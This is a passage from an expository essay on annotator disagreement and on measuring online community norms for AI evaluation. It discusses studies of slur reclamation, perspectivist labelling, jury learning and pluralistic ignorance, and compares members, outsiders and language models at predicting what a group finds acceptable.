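A high GAI can also be misleading. The highest value in either dataset was 2.2, for people over 50 in the region around China. Their in-group cohesion was only 0.137, and the ratio was high because they agreed even less with everyone else (0.061). A test-maker who wants a single judge should therefore look at in-group cohesion first.

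### Members and their own slurs

People reclaim a slur against their group when they use it among themselves as a sign of pride or closeness. Outsiders could easily mistake such uses for abuse, so members seem the natural judges. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested how well members agree about the f-word (a slur against gay men), the n-word and the b-word.

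The researchers recruited participants through Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people in AI research. Fifty-four people completed a screening survey, and 21 finished the task. Six of them judged the f-word, six the n-word and nine the b-word, and each belonged to a community that had reclaimed the word they judged. They received no training because the researchers thought people in this field already understood the importance of careful annotation.

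Each slur had its own set of 100 posts, which the annotators read without seeing who had written them. They labelled the target of the slur, the context and the kind of reclamation, if any, and said whether the use was derogatory. Then they said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

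The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the main questions. Researchers usually consider 0.8 high.

| Question | F-word | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Who is the target? | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| What kind of reclamation is it? | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is not? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

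Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post said that certain women wanted "a lemonade moment". One person took this as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Some posts did not contain a slur, such as those where the b-word referred to a dog or the f-word to a cigarette.

Interviews with seven of the annotators revealed deeper differences. A transgender annotator did not reclaim the f-word, because they saw it as a word gay men had reclaimed and themselves as an outsider to it. One annotator who judged the n-word had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common. Those who judged the b-word had mostly heard it as an insult when they were young and came across its friendlier uses later, at college or online.

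Chance and colleagues conclude that membership alone does not guarantee reliable labels. The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that the communities have no shared norms. The researchers asked annotators what they themselves would want a model to report, not what other members would expect. In Bicchieri's terms, the study measured personal opinions. Its participants also came from several countries and may have had little to do with each other. Twenty regulars from one group chat might agree far more about how people there may use these words.

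The annotators may even share a norm despite the alpha of −0.06. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought that only Black people should use it. If annotators want to report almost every post by an author who isn't Black, their answers will hardly vary, and alpha can be low even though they mostly agree. For example, if each annotator independently reported 95% of the posts, two of them would agree on 90.5%, but alpha would be about zero because chance would produce the same agreement.

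The study also had no outsiders as judges, so it can't show whether members judged the posts better or worse than outsiders would have.

The researchers compared the members with Perspective, a widely used Google service that scores text for toxicity. For each post, they measured the distance between Perspective's score for "identity attack", from 0 to 1, and the share of annotators who would report the post. The comparison is reasonable because, as Bhandari explains, Perspective's developers train it to predict the share of annotators who see an attribute in a text, although an identity attack is not quite the same as a post that someone wants reported.

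| Average gap from Perspective | F-word | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the author is a member | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| If the author is not | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Perspective scores only the text, so it gives a post the same score whoever the author is. For posts containing the n-word, its scores were close to what the annotators wanted when the author was not Black, but far from what they wanted when the author was Black. It gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40. A platform that relied on these scores would probably remove many posts by Black users that Black annotators would have left up.

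Some of the largest gaps involved easy mistakes. Perspective scored a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it, apparently because the post used British slang. It also mis-scored a post that paraphrased lyrics by the rapper Noname. Perspective is a specialised classifier, and a current language model might well recognise the slang and the lyrics, but it still couldn't determine from the text alone whether the author was Black.

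Some dataset makers now record such disagreements. *GENDIS* (2026), a collection of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, keeps every annotator's label because people's beliefs and social positions can affect how they judge gender norms.

### Activists and amateurs

Test-makers can also recruit people for their political expertise. In 2016 Zeerak Waseem compared labels for racism and sexism on Twitter from feminist and antiracist activists, who served as experts, with labels from amateurs, who took part without any selection. The amateurs labelled more of the material as hate speech than the activists, even though, according to Chance and colleagues, both groups had received training.

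Goyal and colleagues describe the amateurs' extra labels as mistakes, which assumes that the activists were right. The activists had presumably thought harder about what makes a statement racist, and may have been less likely to react to a single ugly word. But antiracist activists need not belong to the group under attack, and most members of that group are not activists. Goyal and colleagues also object that Waseem grouped feminists and antiracists together, although knowing a lot about sexism doesn't make someone an expert on racism.

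Belonging to a group does not make someone an expert on how a particular community talks. Goyal and colleagues cite later work in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in language typical of Black users as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in language typical of white users.

Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Suum Cuique*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They trained a separate classifier on Reddit comments from each of five American minority communities, to measure how closely a text resembles each community's writing. They applied the classifiers to tweets labelled as sexist in a dataset they credit to Waseem. Of these tweets, 45.5% closely resembled the comments from African American forums, compared with 3.9% to 13.9% for the other four communities. In a small follow-up, community members rejected the labels in most of the cases they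 saw.

Khalid and colleagues reason that a community is unlikely to forbid what its members often write. This is plausible, but people can disapprove of common behaviour, as the littered parking garage showed. Their classifiers had also learned only to distinguish each community from the other four. They could therefore match a tweet to the African American forums simply because its style was even less like that of the other communities.

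A norm can belong to a forum rather than to a demographic group. On most of Reddit, users treat "autistic" as an insult and object to it, but on r/wallstreetbets, a forum about risky investments, members use it to describe themselves. An autistic person who has never visited the forum could say whether the word offends her, but not whether the regulars would object to it.

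## What should an evaluation do when judges disagree?

A dataset may mix labels from an autistic person and an r/wallstreetbets regular without recording who gave which. Test-makers usually want one reference label per item, so they take a majority vote and discard the other labels. Some NLP researchers think test-makers should keep all the labels, and have built several methods for using them.

### Keeping the labels apart

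Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call this position perspectivism. Its central idea is that people can label the same item differently without any of them being wrong. Cabitza et al. also reject the assumption that disagreement is always bad, and argue that a majority vote can represent the voters poorly. When 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, for example, none of them agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time.

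Some of those minority diagnoses were presumably mistakes, since a patient's condition doesn't depend on who looks at the image. Cabitza and colleagues accept that labels can result from error or inattention, and they list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem.

Perspectivism has a weak form and a strong form:

- Under weak perspectivism, the test-maker collects labels from many people but may then reduce them to one, for example by a weighted vote. Even a meeting counts, if all the experts can give their views before the group settles on a position.
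- Under strong perspectivism, she keeps all the labels and uses them to train or test models.

A test-maker who follows the weak form can therefore end up with the same reference label as one who has never heard of perspectivism.

*Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 37 publications and found that evaluation was one of the least developed areas. Of the 21 datasets it lists, 14 come with no information about the annotators. One of the exceptions contains 1,120 tweets about Brexit, labelled for hate speech by three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three researchers with western backgrounds, so users can compare the two groups. For the 14 datasets without annotator information, users can't tell whether the minority labels came from insiders or from people who weren't paying attention.

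### Ten labels for the grandmother story

Suppose ten people judge whether the history forum should keep the grandmother story. The three regulars all say "remove". Of the seven passers-by, six say "keep" and one says "remove".

A majority vote gives "keep" by six to four. This is very weak evidence even of what most people like these annotators think, because ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 75% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators for yes/no questions, so that a statistically significant majority can emerge. But if the extra annotators were also passers-by, their votes would only make it look more certain that the forum's answer is wrong.

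A soft label records the distribution of answers, in this case 60% "keep" and 40% "remove". Researchers often use cross-entropy to measure how far a model's prediction is from a soft label:

loss = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the share of judges who say "remove" and q is the probability the model gives to "remove". A lower loss is better, and the loss is lowest when q equals p. The table shows how three models would score on the grandmother story.

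| Model's probability of "remove" | Loss against all ten labels | Loss against the regulars' labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 | 3.00 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 0.05 |

The third model is closest to the regulars' view, but it gets the worst score when measured against all ten labels, even worse than the first model, which is confidently wrong about the forum. So keeping all the labels doesn't help if most of them come from the wrong people.

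Other methods predict each annotator's label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, divides models of disagreement into three families. The oldest, which includes Dawid and Skene's model, assumes one true label and treats departures from it as errors. Models in the second family process the text in the same way for everyone but have a separate final component for each annotator. Models in the third represent each annotator as a list of numbers and learn how these combine with the text to produce a label. This works better when there are thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few items.

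If the ten people had labelled enough other answers, a model from the second or third family could predict how each of them would label the grandmother story, but someone would still have to decide what to do with the ten predictions.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, leave that decision to the user. They object that a soft label shows how many people disagree but not who they are. Their system lets the user choose who sits on a simulated jury, and works as follows:

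1. The user allots seats according to characteristics in the data, such as six seats for women and six for men.
2. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who match, and predicts how each would label the item.
3. It combines the predictions into a verdict, by majority vote for yes/no questions and by averaging for ratings.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median jury's decision, along with how often the juries differed.

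The table shows what each method would output for the grandmother story, assuming the models predict all ten people correctly. The juries have five seats.

| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Keep |
| Soft label | 60% keep, 40% remove |
| Models of each annotator | "Remove" for the three regulars and one passer-by, "keep" for the other six |
| Jury of two regulars and three passers-by | Keep (57% of juries) |
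| Jury of three regulars and two passers-by | Remove (all juries) |

Giving a regular one more seat on the jury reverses the verdict. Gordon and colleagues' system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, which would show a test-maker how much the result depends on her choice of jurors.

The system was trained on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280 annotators. Eighteen moderators of online communities then composed juries, which had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model. Some improvement was to be expected, because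 a model that predicts the same rating for everyone can't be right about people who disagree.

The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were closer to the norms of the moderators' communities. Showing that would require comparing the verdicts with what members of those communities think. Whoever picks the jury can also select jurors only by characteristics that the dataset records. Gordon and colleagues imagine Saanvi, who runs a news-sharing site and picks a jury that better represents her users. But the jurors come from an existing dataset, so possibly none of them has ever visited her site. They could match her users in age and gender and still know nothing about how people there treat each other.

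### Predicting unusual annotators

Even if the dataset records who is a regular, the models may predict the regulars badly. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and reported that such models work best for annotators who agree with others. They gave each annotator a disagreement score, the average share of other annotators who labelled the same text differently. On the grandmother story, six of the other nine people disagree with each regular, so each regular scores 0.67. A passer-by who wants to keep the story scores 0.44.

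Prediction error here is the average squared error divided by the square of the rating scale's range. An annotator whose disagreement score was one standard deviation higher had an error about 0.025 higher. On a scale from 0 to 100, that increase would turn a typical error of 20 points into one of about 25.

The number of labels an annotator had given made no significant difference to how well a model predicted that annotator's labels. Having the three regulars label more answers might therefore not make a model much better at predicting their labels, although the study only found correlations and did not test the effect of adding labels.

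The finding has at least two possible explanations. The algorithms may be bad at learning views that few people share, or some of the annotators who disagree with others may be careless, and no algorithm can predict random answers. If carelessness explains most of the effect, regulars with unusual but consistent views might be easy to predict.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want high performance should focus on guidelines that increase agreement. This could be bad advice for a panel that mixes a forum's regulars with passers-by. If the guidelines reflected the passers-by's idea of the forum, they would raise agreement by making the regulars give wrong answers. A test-maker can avoid this by separately checking how well a model predicts the regulars' answers, whatever its average score.

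### Opinions, rules and norms

Whether agreement is desirable depends on what the labels are for. Röttger and colleagues, who measured how much detailed guidelines increase agreement on hate speech, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, people report their own beliefs, much as they would in a survey, while in prescriptive annotation they apply the single belief set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

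A researcher who studies attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, which capture a range of beliefs, while a company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, which apply one belief consistently. Such policies can be very detailed. In 2021, a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators. Röttger and colleagues argue that most NLP datasets neither capture a clear range of beliefs nor apply one consistently.

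The meaning of a disagreement depends on what the annotators were asked to do. If they were asked to apply guidelines, either someone has misapplied them or the guidelines are inadequate, and the test-maker should find out which. If they were asked for their own beliefs, they may hold different beliefs, or one of them may have made a mistake. Kappa can't distinguish between these explanations. Frenda and colleagues place perspectivist annotation firmly in the descriptive category, where annotators report their own beliefs.

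On a forum that bans anecdotes, a passer-by who says that the grandmother story complies with the rules has misapplied a rule, and other people can correct him. If he says that he loves the story, they can't tell him that he doesn't, although he might press the wrong button or change his mind tomorrow.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guidelines they relied on for each item, because most annotation projects lose this information. Such records would also help when people apply a forum's rules. Two people might both label the grandmother story "remove", one because it has no sources and the other because he thinks personal stories are off topic. Their labels match, but they would probably disagree about a well-sourced personal story.

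Like a taste, a community norm depends on what people think and may not be written down. But a judge can be wrong about it, as with a rule. If nearly all the regulars expect each other to reject unsourced stories, a visitor who says they would accept one is wrong, even if he is sincere.

Neither descriptive nor prescriptive annotation therefore suits a norm on its own. Descriptive annotation would usually collect the regulars' personal opinions, while prescriptive annotation needs guidelines that may not exist. A test-maker can combine them by first surveying the regulars about what they expect of each other. If the regulars mostly agree, she can turn their answers into guidelines for trained annotators and treat departures from the guidelines as errors. If they are divided, she can keep the distribution of their answers.

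The survey may be the expensive part. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of beliefs about an item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the relevant population. Consensus models need far fewer people, but only because they assume one shared answer. A small forum may not have a hundred regulars, and its regulars may not want to label posts for a company. The test-maker should also go back to the regulars with cases that the guidelines don't settle.

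### Valid views and wrong reports

The six passers-by who want to keep the grandmother story gave labels that are wrong as reports of the forum's norm. This is a difficulty for perspectivism, because if every perspective is valid, the test-maker seems to have no reason to leave theirs out.

A perspectivist can reply that a label is valid only as evidence about the population it represents. Cabitza and colleagues want labels to represent "the population of interest", and Röttger and colleagues say that anyone who collects descriptive labels must first decide whom the labels should represent. A company can use the passers-by's labels to learn how casual visitors would react to the story. If it wants to test whether its model knows the forum's norms, it should leave those labels out or report them separately, which it can do without claiming that the passers-by have bad taste.

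This is a good reply, but the test-maker still has to choose the population before she can know which labels count, and she can't use a measure of accuracy to choose it. Xu and Jurgens similarly complain that fairness research mostly reports how results differ between groups without defining what result would be fair.

Labels from the right population can still contain mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the regulars were equally inconsistent, two regulars with the same views would still disagree about 25% of the time. A test-maker should ask some regulars the same questions twice before concluding that the forum is divided.

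Frenda and colleagues describe another check, which mixes in items with objective answers and uses only those to judge whether an annotator is reliable. On a forum, these items could be obvious spam, but visitors would recognise it as easily as regulars. To test knowledge as well as attention, the test-maker needs some items that visitors would probably get wrong, such as popular answers that the moderators removed.

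An evaluation can also estimate a separate answer for each group. Xu and Jurgens describe NUTMEG, a method that does this for demographic groups and also estimates the annotators' competence. If it worked equally well with regulars and passers-by as the groups, it would return "remove" for the regulars and "keep" for the passers-by. Unlike a simple count of the regulars' votes, it could also give less weight to a careless regular. But with only three regulars, its estimates of their competence would be very uncertain.

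Sometimes the regulars will remain divided after all these checks. If 60% of them expect a certain kind of answer to be removed and 40% don't, the forum may have no settled norm about it. A majority vote would mark a model wrong for agreeing with the other 40%. It would be fairer to ask the model to predict the split, or to drop the item from a test of whether the model follows the forum's norms.

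### Letting the judges talk

Judges can also try to resolve their disagreements by discussing them. Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, tried this with speech about autism. An autistic researcher led the project. Six annotators labelled sentences from Twitter and Reddit as ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) or not. Four of the six were neurodivergent, which is a broader category than autistic. They worked in several rounds, labelling new sentences each time and then discussing the ones that had divided them most.

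Agreement was worse than chance in the first round (−0.3), rose to 0.2 in the second, and eventually reached a moderate level. But the researchers also changed the labels between rounds in response to the annotators' comments. They first separated implicit from explicit ableism, later separated ableist speech in general from speech against autistic people, and then dropped both distinctions. They also rewrote the definitions and added a glossary.

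To compare the rounds, the researchers converted every label to either "anti-autistic" or "not anti-autistic", so the scores can't have risen just because they were calculated over a different number of categories. The clearer labels may still have made the task easier. No comparison group used the new labels without discussing them, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from discussion.

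Discussion changed some annotators' minds. One sentence, written in the style of a research summary, described an "atypical" response to fear in young children with autism. The annotators first labelled it implicitly ableist. After discussing the idea that "atypical" treats non-autistic brains as the normal ones, they labelled it explicitly ableist.

The annotators may have learned something about how autistic people hear the word, or the more confident speakers may have persuaded the others. When they worked as a group, the annotators felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" and tended to choose "unrelated" instead, which suggests that social pressure had some effect. In the bullying study, the students' agreement also rose sharply after a workshop, although the rule they agreed on was their own.

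Discussion also helped explain why people disagreed. More than half of the difficult sentences needed more context. One was about someone having a bad "Autism Speaks race", and the annotators didn't know what the event was or what the writer thought of Autism Speaks, an organisation that autistic activists criticise. A vote or a soft label would not have shown that the annotators lacked this context.

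Cabitza and colleagues would count such discussions as weak perspectivism if everyone can speak but the group settles on one answer. A test-maker who wants to preserve more of the individual views can record each person's label before and after the discussion, which would also show who changed their mind. Keeping these labels matters most when insiders are outnumbered. Rizvi and colleagues warn that if most annotators are not autistic and are less sensitive to anti-autistic speech, a majority vote will favour their view over the autistic annotators' view. They recommend asking autistic people which distinctions matter to them, including the one between implicit and explicit speech, which the study's own annotators had agreed to drop.

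## Do members, outsiders or models best predict what a group thinks?

Autistic people's reports of what they find offensive are evidence about their own views, but their reports of what other autistic people find offensive are only as reliable as their knowledge of each other. Members of a group are often wrong about what the others think, so an outsider or a language model might predict the group's views better than its members do.

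### What members get wrong about each other

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group privately hold one view but believe that most of the others hold a different one. Drinking at American universities is a well-known example. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) write in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* that most students believe their peers are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are. Most of them must be wrong, since they are each other's peers. Earlier experiments found the same mistake even when students compared themselves with their own friends.

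In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) measured a mistake of this kind in Saudi Arabia. They gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh in sessions of 30, each drawn from one area of the city. The average man knew 15 of the 29 others in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers paid the men for accurate guesses of how many others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low. In a national online sample of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed and 92% guessed too low.

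These men were insiders guessing about their neighbours, with money at stake. They probably guessed badly because they seldom talked about the subject. In a further survey, men who often discussed it with male friends and relatives were only slightly wrong about other men's views, while men who rarely discussed it were very wrong. To check whether the men had told researchers what the researchers wanted to hear, Bursztyn and colleagues asked some of them only how many statements on a list they supported, so that nobody could tell which ones. Estimated support was still 80%.

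A group that misjudges itself on one question may do better or worse on a related one. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimate among both men and women, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family.

The men's mistaken beliefs also affected what they did. When the researchers told a random half of the Riyadh participants how many men in their session had agreed, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%. In Bicchieri's terms, the men's expectations of each other had helped to sustain a norm that few of them privately supported. A test-maker should therefore ignore the men's guesses about each other when measuring how many approve, but needs those guesses to identify the norm.

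The regulars on the history forum have an advantage over the men in Riyadh because they watch moderators delete unsourced answers every day. They are probably good at predicting each other's reaction to a missing source, but may be much worse at guessing how many of the others secretly enjoy family stories.

### Paying people to give the same answer

The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) devised a way to ask about shared expectations directly, using a coordination game. Participants read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action would be. They earn a bonus if their rating matches the one most other participants gave. Their best strategy is therefore to give the rating they expect from the others, who are trying to do the same, rather than report their own taste.

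A regular who enjoyed the grandmother story would still label it "unacceptable" in a game with other regulars, and that label is much closer to the forum's norm than her own opinion is.

Bursztyn and colleagues paid participants to guess how many others in the room privately approved of women working, and most guessed wrong. A coordination game would instead have paid each man for matching the others' answers, so he would have had reason to call women's work inappropriate if he expected them to. All 30 men could have given that answer and collected the bonus, even though about 26 of them privately disagreed with it. Coordination games can therefore recover a shared expectation even when it rests on a mistake, which makes them good for measuring norms but not private opinions.

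Paying participants to match the majority works only if they know whom they have to match. Suppose a test-maker puts two regulars in a room with eight passers-by. If the regulars can guess that the passers-by will answer "acceptable", they will earn more by giving that answer than by reporting what they know about the community's norms. The test-maker should fill the session with regulars and tell them that the other participants are regulars too.

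### Estimating a percentage

Amin and colleagues asked members, outsiders and language models to predict what percentage of women, men and non-binary people would call each of 120 online comments toxic. The reference labels average members' own verdicts, which came from about 55 women and 54 men per comment, but only 15 non-binary people. The human predictors were different people who never saw these verdicts, and they chose a band such as 51–60%. The models gave a single number.

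Amin and colleagues treat all of these judges as estimators of a number that none of them can see. Suppose that k judges estimate the share of a group that objects to an item. Each estimate equals the true share, plus a bias μ that is common to all the judges, plus a deviation of the judge's own that averages out to zero. V is the variance of these deviations, and γ is the correlation between the deviations of any two judges. (Deviations can be correlated because the judges read the same websites, for example.)

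Averaging the k estimates leaves the bias unchanged. To find the variance of the average, add up k variances of V and k(k − 1) covariances of γV, and divide by k²:

[kV + k(k − 1)γV] / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V/k

The expected squared error is the squared bias plus this variance:

MSE = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Only the last term shrinks as the test-maker adds judges. The other two set a floor that no number of judges can get below.

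Suppose 70% of a forum's regulars object to an item, and a test-maker estimates that share by asking one regular, picked at random, for her own view. If she objects, the estimate is 100%, which is off by 0.3. If she doesn't, it is 0%, which is off by 0.7. The expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The estimate is unbiased because a randomly picked regular has a 70% chance of objecting. If the test-maker averages the answers of k such regulars, and they answer independently, the expected squared error is 0.21/k.

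Now suppose outsiders estimate the percentage and guess 55% on average, a bias of −0.15. Their estimates have a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20 points), and the correlation between any two estimates is 0.25. One outsider has an expected squared error of 0.0225 + 0.04 = 0.0625. As more outsiders' estimates are averaged, the expected squared error approaches 0.0225 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.0325.

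| Number of judges | Members' own views | Outsiders' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.0700 | 0.0425 |
| 5 | 0.0420 | 0.0385 |
| 7 | 0.0300 | 0.0368 |
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.0340 |

A single outsider predicts a group's view much better than a single member does, mostly because a member's yes or no is a crude estimate when, say, 70% of the group agrees. But seven members together predict it better than any number of these outsiders.

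The more united the group is, the fewer members the test-maker needs to ask. If 95% of the regulars object, one regular's view has an expected squared error of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and asking two regulars reduces it to about 0.024. Two members would predict the group's view better than any number of outsiders with the same bias and correlation as before. Regulars should be this united about a settled norm, at least if the test-maker asks what they expect of each other rather than what they enjoy.

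Members can also estimate percentages, and a regular who says "about 65%" is much closer to the truth than one who says yes or no. But members' estimates can all be biased in the same direction, whereas honest reports of their own views have no such bias. In Riyadh, the average of the men's own answers was correct by definition. The average of their guesses would have been too low, and recruiting more men from the same neighbourhoods would not have corrected it.

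### One model against a few members

In Amin and colleagues' main comparison, a single estimate from a GPT model had a lower error than a single person's estimate for all three groups, even when the person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many members would call a comment toxic. The models were less biased, and some overestimated instead. Averaging several people's estimates reduced the error a lot at first, and then the improvement levelled off, as the formula predicts. Asking the same model repeatedly helped little because it gave nearly the same answer every time.

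The model also did about as well as the average of three to five women's own labels. That helps a test-maker who can afford only one or two annotators per item, but the accuracy is modest. When 70% of a group objects to an item, the average of three members' own views has an expected squared error of 0.070, or a typical error of about 26 percentage points. With five members, these fall to 0.042 and about 20 points.

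People were less accurate when they estimated the views of the opposite sex, especially when women estimated men's. Amin and colleagues suggest that outsiders may picture the wrong members of the group and may also judge the comment by their own standards, and that these two mistakes reinforce each other. If the first lowers an estimate by 0.05 and the second by 0.10, the total bias is −0.15 and its square is 0.0225, compared with 0.0125 if the two are squared separately and added. A model's mistakes come from different stages of its training, so they may be less likely to shift its estimate in the same direction. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers could not measure the two mistakes separately, and it does not predict that men would lose less accuracy than women.

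Amin and colleagues tested models from several developers. Some did worse than people, so the choice of model was enough to reverse the result. Further training after a model had learned from raw text had mixed effects. In one 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, it cut the variance of the estimates from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the average bias from about 1 point to 10. A test-maker who got nearly the same estimate every time might mistake that consistency for accuracy.

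Longer reasoning sometimes made models less accurate. For a comment declaring that all men are trash, a version of Qwen3 had to estimate the percentage of non-binary people who would call it toxic. It reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and answered 42%, but the true figure was 89%. The model had started applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how people would react.

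### Knowing what is particular to a group

A judge can do well at this task by recognising comments that nearly everyone dislikes. To test for knowledge of a particular group, Amin and colleagues compared the difference between two groups' labels on each comment with the difference between a judge's estimates for those groups. A judge who gives the same estimate for men and women can have a low error on both, but gets no credit on this test.

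For men and women, the correlation between real and estimated differences was 0.27 for members' estimates, 0.35 for outsiders' and 0.34 for the best model, GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. None of the models differed significantly from the members. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for members' estimates, and most models did significantly worse. GPT-5.1 scored 0.08 at its highest reasoning setting, but was about as good as the members with less reasoning.

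Even the best of these correlations is low, so neither humans nor models were very good at predicting where the groups would differ. Neither could predict differences between women and non-binary people at all, and Amin and colleagues infer that these two groups largely agree. But only 15 non-binary people labelled each comment, so if 70% of all non-binary people find a comment toxic, the label will typically be off by about 12 percentage points by chance. An error that large can hide a small difference or create a false one.

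A forum has the same problem. Spam is unwelcome almost everywhere on Reddit and a careful essay is welcome in most places, so a model could predict most of r/AskHistorians' verdicts without knowing that forum's particular norms. The grandmother story is informative because other forums would keep it. A test-maker could ask the model to predict the reactions of r/AskHistorians and a more relaxed history forum, then check whether the predicted differences match the real ones.

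Small groups are harder for models to predict. Amin and colleagues also tested 16 models on 350 chatbot conversations that people from several demographic groups had rated for safety. All 16 made larger errors for college-educated women than for college-educated people in general, and still larger errors for college-educated Black or Latina women. The models also generally did worse for less common racial and age groups, probably because they were trained on less text by or about these people, or learned stereotypes from it.

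But the reference labels also get less reliable as the group shrinks. If only a handful of raters fit a narrow description, the label reflects the group's views but also those raters' personal habits, which no judge could predict. The pattern also did not hold for every narrow group. Several models were more accurate for Generation Z men with no more than a high-school education than for Generation Z as a whole, perhaps because such men are well represented online. A forum's size may therefore matter less than how much of its conversation the model was trained on.

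### Reading in church

The most striking result in favour of models concerns everyday manners. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride, to make 555 scenarios. Coincidentally, 555 Americans took part. Each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

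GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.89). They were off by 0.68 points on average, and none of the 555 people came as close with their own ratings. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, the only ratings people could give, the model was still closer than 553 of them. Three newer models were also closer to the average than at least 96% of the participants.

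However, the researchers asked the models to predict the average rating, but asked the people how appropriate they found each behaviour. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and argue that appropriateness ratings mostly reflect a shared standard rather than personal preference. This argument has some merit, since someone who loves singing on buses may still rate it as inappropriate. But people also disagree about how strict the standard is, and the researchers didn't ask them to set their own views aside.

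In a typical scenario, the published standard error for the average of 40 ratings was 0.32, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40). If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a rater who honestly gives her own opinion will typically be about 1.6 points from the average, even if she knows exactly what the average is. By the same reasoning, the average of about six people's ratings would have been as accurate as GPT-4.5, which is close to the three to five labels in Amin and colleagues' study. Both results show that a good estimate of a group's average is closer to that average than one person's opinion is, but not that the model understands the norm better than people do. A fair test would ask people to predict the average too.

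Some of GPT-4.5's mistakes suggest it lacked knowledge any churchgoer has. It rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4, probably because they were thinking of hymn books and scripture. It rated mumbling at the movies 1.3, while people rated it 4.0, perhaps because they thought mumbling is the most considerate way to talk during a film.

The four models also tended to make the same mistakes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. If their errors were equally large, averaging the four models' predictions would leave about 62% (0.49 + 0.51/4) of a single model's error variance. Amin and colleagues also found that mixing models from different developers helped only modestly, and that the mixture often did worse than the best single model.

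All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may well judge the hymn book case correctly. More importantly, models that predict American manners well may not do so for small communities. People have written about behaviour at job interviews for decades, while the expectations of a forum with a few hundred regulars may be recorded only in its own threads.

### Predicting members and imitating them

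Amin and colleagues asked models to estimate what share of a group would object. Many researchers instead tell a model to answer as if it were a member, which is a different task.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares models' imitations of identity groups with answers from members and outsiders. The study recruited 3,200 Americans and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open-ended questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers instructed four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to answer from the perspective of each identity. They then used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders'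 imitations.

One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, this was true in more than half of the comparisons for non-binary people, people with impaired vision, Generation Z and women, but in fewer than a third for white people.

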